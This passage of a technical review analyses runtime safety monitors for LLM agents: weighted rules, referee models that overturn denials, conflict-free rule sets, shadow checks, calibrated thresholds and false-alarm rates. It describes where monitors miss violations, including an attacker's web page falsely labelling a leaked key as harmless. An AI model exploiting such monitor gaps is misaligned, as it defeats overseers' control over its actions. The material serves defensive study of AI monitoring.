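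If every rule is a prohibition, not acting satisfies them all, and the difference can't be above zero as long as the weights are positive. With ε at zero, any violation blocks the action, as under deny-overrides. With ε above zero, the method blocks even harmless actions. The weights matter only when ε is negative. At −0.3, for example, the monitor allows violations with a total weight of up to about 0.62. It would allow an action that violates one rule with a weight of 0.4 but block an action that violates two such rules.

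This ability to add up weak evidence is the best argument for weights. Chen and colleagues also favor weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate or less important, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms. They learn the weights from actions that people or simulations have labelled safe or unsafe. The training penalty is zero if the difference has the right sign and otherwise equals the size of the difference. But setting all the weights to zero makes every difference zero, which also minimizes the penalty. An implementer can prevent this by requiring a minimum difference in the right direction. ShieldAgent's low false positive rate is consistent with a benefit from weighting, but the paper has no comparison with the weights switched off.

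Weights also make a verdict harder to explain, since the effect of one rule depends on all the others. Skipping a rule makes the monitor more lenient if the rule prohibits the action and stricter if the rule favours it. In the example, a monitor with ε at −0.3 that skipped the rule about the user's request would accidentally block the leak it would otherwise allow.

### Letting a model overrule the rules

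Yang and colleagues want every decision to rest on explicit facts that an auditor can check, so they object to ShieldAgent's probabilities. In QuadSentinel, code tests the rules by ordinary logic and identifies the predicates responsible for each violation. The referee, a language model, then makes the final decision. Its prompt instructs it not to assume an action is unsafe just because a policy is listed as possibly violated.

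In the main experiments, the referee has two stages. GPT-4o-mini decides first, and GPT-4o can then reverse its denials but not its approvals. Yang and colleagues compared this setup with a single referee on AgentHarm. They also ran the whole guard on the open model Qwen3-235B, with a single referee.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-4o | 85.2% | 2.3% | 97.4% |
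| Single referee | 100.0% | 34.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, single referee | 88.6% | 15.9% | 84.8% |

Assuming 176 tasks of each kind, as earlier for this test, the single referee blocked all the harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, while the two-stage referee blocked 150 harmful tasks and 4 harmless ones. If the single referee behaves like the first stage, the second stage released 56 harmless tasks and 26 harmful ones, so almost a third of its reversals were wrong. Yang and colleagues correctly describe the second stage as crucial for precision, but it also overturns correct denials.

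Whether this is a good trade depends on how common harmful tasks are. If one task in 1,000 is harmful, then over 10,000 tasks the second stage would prevent about 3,200 false alarms and let through one or two more harmful tasks. That is probably worthwhile for reversible actions. For irreversible ones, the operator could ask the user whenever the two models' verdicts differ, instead of relying on the larger model's verdict.

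The referee corrected the logic on the two actions that the monitor misjudged, the search for dark net markets and the deletion of a temporary log file. In both cases, a wrong predicate led the logic to find a rule violation, but the referee allowed the action. It allowed the search because looking up these markets is not the same as taking part in them.

Both choices were sensible, but they weaken the claim that QuadSentinel's decisions are machine-checked. Yang and colleagues write that the guard acts "only when a target sequent is proven", where a *sequent* is a formal statement that certain facts lead to a conclusion. QuadSentinel therefore blocks an action only if the logic has found a violation, but this doesn't guarantee that it blocks every action with a proven violation. That guarantee would matter more for safety. A model also supplies the facts for the proof, so even a correct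 proof can start from a wrong predicate.

The referee's input may also include text written by an attacker. A web page could falsely label a key as a harmless test key, and the referee might accept that label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the language models in their guard.

In both examples, the rule was right and a predicate was wrong. A safer design would let the referee challenge only the value of a predicate, and code would then test the rule again. The final decision would still follow from the rules, and the log would show which value the referee had changed. This would also correct the stored value, which could otherwise cause another false alarm later. For a few rules, such as the one against publishing secrets, the operator could require a person's approval before the referee changes a predicate to a more lenient value.

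In QuadSentinel's design, if the component that tests the rules has low confidence in a result, it requests more predicate evaluations before the referee is involved. This is a reasonable way to handle a conflict between "allow" and "unknown", but the published algorithm omits the step, and no experiment tests it separately.

### Removing conflicts before deployment

A builder can also rewrite the rules so that they never disagree. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks its rules for disagreements before using them. A language model converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, the recipient and the authorisation. Each field has a limited list of possible values. A rule sets conditions on these fields and a decision to allow or refuse.

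Two rules *conflict* if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible record satisfies the conditions of both. For example:

- Refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external.
- Allow if the authorisation is "approved".

The refusal rule and the allow rule conflict because both apply when an agent sends confidential data to an external recipient with approval. A program can detect this by checking whether any field would need two incompatible values for both rules to apply. Here none would, so the program rejects the pair and returns a record that matches both rules as evidence. One repair is to limit the refusal to actions without approval, which makes the allow rule an explicit exception. Another is to limit the allow rule to internal recipients. The first repair would permit the disputed action and the second would refuse it, so someone has to decide what the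 policy should be. VEPA has a language model propose the repair and tests it against labelled examples from earlier use.

A rule can be free of conflicts and still be wrong, so VEPA activates it only after enough labelled examples support it. A cautious upper estimate of the rule's error rate must stay below a limit. With an illustrative limit of 10%, a confidence level of 95% and no prior preference for any error rate, a rule would need 28 supporting examples and no contradictions. A serious but rare danger may not produce that many examples, in which case the operator would need to add a rule for it by hand.

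Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on a mixed stream of cases from three agent-safety benchmarks, with feedback after each batch. Its F1 score was about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best guard that stores its lessons as ordinary text. Removing the verifier lowered VEPA's score by 0.13. The verifier checks for both invalid rules and conflicts, so it is unclear how much the conflict check contributed.

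VEPA's guarantee covers only what happens after the language model has filled in the record. If the model marks confidential data as public, the rules will consistently give the wrong answer. The builder also has to express every relevant distinction in the fixed fields, which is hard for questions such as whether an email's tone is professional.

Skipping rules is less dangerous when the rules never conflict. All the rules that apply to an action agree, so skipping some of them can't reverse the decision. The monitor either reaches the same decision through another rule or has no verdict because none of the rules it checked apply. Skipping a rule that would have refused an action therefore lets the action through only if the monitor treats the lack of a verdict as permission.

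VEPA has little need to skip rules, because code evaluates a rule with three conditions in about 0.25 milliseconds. Some actions still get no verdict from the rules, because no active rule covers them. By the end of the tests on the separate benchmarks, VEPA's rules covered 80% to 89% of the cases. In the full system, a language model judges the rest, but unlike QuadSentinel's referee, it can't overrule an active rule.

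## Measuring what skipped checks cost

The operator of a selective monitor can see in its logs how much checking it saved, but not which violations it missed, because a wrongly allowed step looks the same in the log as a rightly allowed one. To measure the misses caused by skipping, the operator has to run a full check on some of the same steps and exclude the misses that a full check would also make.

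### Three places to lose a violation

When a step breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it if three conditions hold:

1. For each predicate in the rule, the monitor either selects it at this step or has a carried-over value that is still correct.
2. The evaluator judges the selected predicates correctly.
3. The final decision upholds the denial.

Recall is then

P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2).

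This holds without any assumption of independence, provided that no other rule catches the same step. A builder who knows only the figures for single predicates has to assume independence to combine them. Suppose a rule has two predicates, and each has a 90% chance of being selected or still correct. The evaluator is right about each one 95% of the time, and the final decision upholds 95% of correct denials. Recall is

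0.9² × 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.69.

Out of 100 violations, the selective monitor misses about 19 because it lacks a value it needs, 8 because the evaluator is wrong and 4 because the final decision overturns a correct denial. A full check would have a recall of 86%, so skipping checks lowers recall by about 16 percentage points. The selective monitor's recall would rise to 75% if the evaluator were 99% accurate, and to 84% if the chance of having each value were 99%. The monitor always has the values it needs for actions that a must-check set covers.

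A 90% chance is generous for similarity search alone, which found the governing rule for at most 60% of the shop's decisions in the τ-bench study. At 60% per predicate, recall would be 31%. However, if the search always finds both predicates of a rule or neither, a 90% chance per predicate gives 77% recall. Recall is also higher than the product of the averages because blatant violations tend to pass all three stages, while subtle ones fail several.

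To measure the three factors, the builder needs a collection of known violations and a log of what the monitor selected, stored, answered and decided for each. The builder can then attribute each miss to the first stage that failed. The builder should also separate the results by rule or type of harm, because an overall average hides differences between them. On AgentHarm, Yang and colleagues report that QuadSentinel stopped all the cybercrime tasks but only 62.5% of the copyright tasks.

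### Why extra checks raise false alarms

Under deny-overrides, each extra rule adds to the false alarms. If each rule wrongly fires on a share r of safe steps and the errors are independent, n rules block a share of

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

The same calculation converts a rate per step into a rate per run. The table uses an error rate of 0.5% per rule and runs of nine steps.

| Rules checked per step | Safe steps blocked | Safe runs blocked at least once |
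|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 50 | 22% | 90% |

An operator can also start from a target rate of interrupted runs and calculate how reliable each rule must be. To interrupt at most 5% of safe nine-step runs, the monitor can block at most 0.57% of safe steps. If it checks 50 rules at each step, each rule can fire wrongly only about once in 9,000 evaluations. Few model-judged rules are likely to be that reliable.

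Real errors tend to cluster, which makes these figures too high. If the evaluator mistakes a harmless test key for a real one, it will probably repeat the mistake at later steps, but that still interrupts only one run. Several rules may also share a faulty predicate. If the errors of all 50 rules always coincided, the monitor would block 0.5% of safe steps instead of 22%. The builder should therefore count interrupted runs directly wherever possible, and use the formula only to estimate the effect of a longer run or a larger rule set.

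### QuadSentinel with more and fewer predicates

Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel on AgentHarm with five limits on the share of predicates it evaluates at each step. The 10% row shows their usual setting of five predicates.

| Share of predicates evaluated | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 84.1% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 97.4% | 85.2% | 2.3% |
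| 15% | 89.5% | 93.7% | 84.7% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 85.2% | 7.4% |

Recall barely changes, and the false positive rate is lowest at 10%. Yang and colleagues conclude that selection saves computation and also keeps irrelevant predicates from distorting the monitor's judgement.

The next table shows reconstructed counts, again assuming 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, numbers that fit every row. The 95% intervals use Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, and treat the tasks as independent.

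| Share evaluated | Harmful tasks caught | Interval for recall | Harmless tasks blocked | Interval for false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 148 | 78–89% | 8 | 2.3–8.7% |
| 10% | 150 | 79–90% | 4 | 0.9–5.7% |
| 15% | 149 | 79–89% | 10 | 3.1–10.1% |
| 40% | 152 | 81–91% | 16 | 5.7–14.3% |
| 100% | 150 | 79–90% | 13 | 4.4–12.2% |

The claim about filtering rests mainly on the difference between 4 false alarms and 13. If selection made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 5% of the time, depending on how many harmless tasks both settings blocked. That is fair evidence only if the tasks are independent, and they may not be, because AgentHarm's 176 tasks are four variations on each of 44 behaviours. If all four variations tend to get the same verdict, the comparison could be between one misjudged behaviour and about three.

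The 10% setting is also the best of five on the same test, so part of its lead is probably luck. The neighbouring settings blocked 8 and 10 harmless tasks. The three smallest settings average about 7 false alarms and the two largest about 15, so evaluating many predicates probably increases false alarms. The evidence doesn't establish that 10% is the best share, or that the best share would be the same for another library.

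The results also don't establish why false alarms increase. A long list of predicates could distract the evaluator, as Yang and colleagues suggest, or more evaluations could simply produce more mistakes. If mistakes were independent and equally common for every predicate, a rate of 2.3% with 5 predicates would grow to about 21% with 50, but the measured rate is 7.4%. One likely reason for the smaller increase is that the predicates closest to the step in wording are also the easiest to misjudge. A search for dark net markets can wrongly trigger a predicate about illegal activity, but it is unlikely to trigger one about deleting system files. To separate the two explanations, a builder could give the evaluator the same predicate in a list of 5 and in a list of 50, and compare the answers.

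Selection doesn't seem to reduce recall here, since the monitor caught 150 harmful tasks both with 5 predicates and with all of them, but the sample is too small to exclude a loss of several points. Two features of the test also suggest that the loss could be larger elsewhere. AgentHarm's harmful tasks are openly malicious, so a similarity search has plenty of wording to match, whereas a leaked key may appear in a file that the agent opened six steps earlier. Yang and colleagues also count a task as blocked when the agent's own model refuses it, and these refusals don't depend on which predicates the monitor selects. In the same test, putting the policies in the agent's prompt, with no separate monitor, gave a recall of 82.4%, so refusals may account for much of the recall in every row and hide the effect of skipping checks.

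The table also has no tokens or seconds for any setting, so it doesn't show what evaluating fewer predicates saved.

### Shadow checks on a running agent

A benchmark can't tell an operator how often the monitor misses violations in the operator's own work. A *shadow check* can, because it is a full check on a sample of real steps, made only to find out what the selective monitor missed. One procedure is as follows:

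1. Before the run, give each kind of step a probability of being sampled. Every kind needs a probability above zero, and the agent must not be able to predict which steps the monitor will sample.
2. Record the selective monitor's verdict before starting the full check, so that the full check can't influence it.
3. Run the full check on all the evidence since the start of the run. If it uses carried-over values instead, it may inherit the same stale values.
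4. Have a person review every step on which the two verdicts differ, and some on which they agree.
5. Weight each result by one divided by the step's sampling probability.

The full check also makes mistakes, so it is useful to review some steps where it agrees with the selective monitor. By the reconstruction above, QuadSentinel missed 26 harmful tasks when it evaluated everything. A shadow check alone measures only the loss from skipping relative to a full check, while these reviews reveal violations that both missed. The selective monitor will also sometimes block a safe step that the full check allows, because it skipped an exception.

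The main difficulty is that violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and 50 of them, or 0.5%, break a rule. A random sample of 200 steps will contain one violation on average and none 37% of the time, which is too few to estimate recall usefully. To estimate a recall near 70% to within 10 points, the builder needs about 80 violations, or 16,000 randomly sampled steps. Computation is a smaller problem. With 50 predicates, fully checking 200 steps takes 10,000 evaluations, which is 20% of what a monitor that checks five predicates per step uses over the 10,000 steps.

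Sampling risky steps at a higher rate finds many more violations with the same 200 checks. Suppose 500 of the steps publish, pay, delete or send something, and 40 of the 50 violations are among them. If the builder samples 160 of these 500 steps and 40 of the other 9,500, the sample will contain about 13 violations instead of one. Each sampled risky step represents 500/160, or about 3.1, risky steps. If the monitor missed 4 of 13 violations, the estimates are about 41 violations and 12 or 13 misses among the risky steps, for a recall of 69%. The 95% interval is still wide, from 42% to 87%, so the operator would have to keep sampling for several such periods.

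The ordinary steps are the weak point of this design, because each sampled step represents about 238 steps. If one of the 40 ordinary samples were a missed violation, the estimate would jump to 278 violations and 250 misses, and estimated recall would fall to 10%. The builder should therefore report risky and ordinary steps separately, and treat a miss among the ordinary steps as a reason to sample more of them. The risky group also has to include shell commands, or the builder will sample very few leaks through `git push`.

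A builder can get a larger sample by planting violations, such as by inserting a key into recorded runs, and keeping the originals as harmless counterparts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 cases of misbehaviour, each paired with a benign answer to the same task. Most of the models that missed less misbehaviour raised more false alarms, which a test on misbehaviour alone would not have revealed. Training a small model on 153,581 examples improved it mainly on misbehaviour similar to the examples. Similarly, a builder who plants only the leaks that the predicates were written to catch will probably overestimate recall.

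### Thresholds with a guarantee

If a monitor produces a score instead of a yes or no, the operator can choose how low the score must fall before the monitor raises an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set this threshold so that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. After each step, a separate model scores how likely the sequence so far is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold, λ, which is the same at every step.

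To choose λ, the operator collects n labelled safe sequences and computes R(λ), the share of them that the monitor would flag at any point. The operator then picks the highest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the condition becomes

(number of runs flagged + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.05,

so the monitor may flag at most four of them. The extra 1 allows for the next, unseen run being a false alarm. It also sets a minimum sample. With fewer than 19 safe runs, no threshold can meet a limit of 5%.

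This rule counts whole sequences, so the operator doesn't have to convert a per-step rate into a per-run rate or assume that errors are independent between steps. Its guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, so one unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too high. A stricter version guarantees the limit at a chosen confidence level. At 90% confidence and a limit of 5%, it needs at least 45 safe runs, and 45 are enough only if the monitor flags none of them.

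Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical solutions and on conversations with harmful content. False alarms stayed within the guarantees. The single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. A more complex method, which trains a separate statistical model for each step, caught more of them but much later. Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. A model trained to detect harm in one of the conversation datasets caught nearly all the harmful cases there, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% in another. Using the answering model's own confidence as the score takes almost no extra computation, but at a false alarm limit of 30% it caught about 50% of wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the scoring model.

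The same method can limit misses instead. The operator uses unsafe sequences and picks the lowest threshold that meets the limit, accepting whatever false alarm rate results. A 5% limit still requires at least 19 sequences, and unsafe ones are much harder to collect than safe ones.

The operator of a selective monitor should calibrate the complete system with skipping switched on, and recalibrate whenever the budget or the ranking changes. Calibration can't make up for skipped checks. If the monitor never evaluates `sensitive_info` in 19% of leaks, nothing lowers the scores for those runs, and a threshold high enough to catch them would flag many ordinary runs as well. As with Calibrate-Then-Delegate, the guarantees may also fail if future runs differ from the calibration runs.

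### How many alarms are false

An operator who sees only the alarms can instead measure the share that are false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from three families of monitors on two benchmarks of recorded agent runs. Between 39.4% and 57.9% were false.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
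|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |

These shares equal one minus precision, so they depend on how common unsafe runs are. On a larger benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false. The AgentDoG model with a share of 45.4% on TraceSafe had a share of 8.8% on Agent-SafetyBench. If one task in 1,000 were harmful and QuadSentinel kept its recall and false positive rate from the 10% setting, about 96% of its alarms would be false.

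Safe and unsafe runs had similar scores, so raising the alarm threshold would not have solved the problem. Yan and colleagues ranked the alarms by the monitors' scores, safest-looking first, and counted the false alarms in the first 20%. Of those 104 alarms, 50 were false, and a random order would have put about 49 there. Their own method, which learns from 40 verified safe runs per setting and from unlabelled alarms, put 65 there. It did better still at the top of the list, where about 23 of the first 27 alarms were false.

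This can save reviewers time, but about four of those 27 alarms were real. Yan and colleagues therefore use the ranking only to decide what people review first, and leave the monitor's decisions in place. Putting likely false alarms first also delays the review of real ones. Because the method starts from alarms, it can't find violations that were missed because a check was skipped.

### More checking in live runs

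Recall and false alarm rates on recorded runs don't fully predict what happens when a monitor intervenes, because the agent reacts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three levels of checking in live runs. The checks use a *world model*, a language model that predicts the consequences of a proposed action. At the first level, the agent gets no predictions. At the second, it can request a prediction at any time and is free to ignore it. At the third, a guard checks every eligible action, blocks those predicted to be unsafe and checks each revised action again.

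The experiments tested four acting models in two environments. HarnessAudit has office-style tasks with limits on tools, files and information flow, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. The table compares runs without predictions and runs with compulsory checks. Safety and completion on HarnessAudit are scores out of 100. The last column is the share of IS-Bench tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

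| Acting model | HarnessAudit safety | HarnessAudit completion | IS-Bench safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Compulsory checks made all four models safer on the office tasks, though three of them completed less of their work. On the household tasks, only Gemini improved. Even that gain is doubtful, because the published percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored tasks without predictions and 31 in 94 with compulsory checks. If those counts are right, the improvement may come from differences in which tasks were scored.

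Average token use rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 per office task, or 6.3 times as many, and to 3.2 times as many per household task. A monitor that checked only some actions might keep most of the benefit and use far fewer tokens, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test one. Their closest test was an optional condition in which the agent chose when to ask for a prediction, and the results are evidence against leaving that choice to the agent. Agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and in at most 16% of the household tasks. On the office tasks, they changed the proposed action after about 90% of the predictions, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Two models scored higher for safety on the office tasks than they did without predictions, and two scored lower.

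Another experiment, with Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks, tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. When the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text but kept the verdict, safety rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. The guard still blocked the same kinds of action, so the explanation apparently helped the agent find an acceptable alternative more than it helped it stay safe. When they reversed the verdicts, so that the guard blocked what it had predicted to be safe, completion fell to 13.7 and the safety score rose to 90.1, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A builder who compares check budgets only by counting violations could therefore choose the one whose false alarms stop the most work.

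Accurate checks of single actions didn't make whole runs safe either. The researchers also let the guard execute each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and judge the real outcome. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Opening the file that contains the API key would pass such a test at step 3, since the agent breaks the rule only when it publishes at step 9. Tests of a selective monitor therefore have to score complete runs, including what the agent does after each denial.
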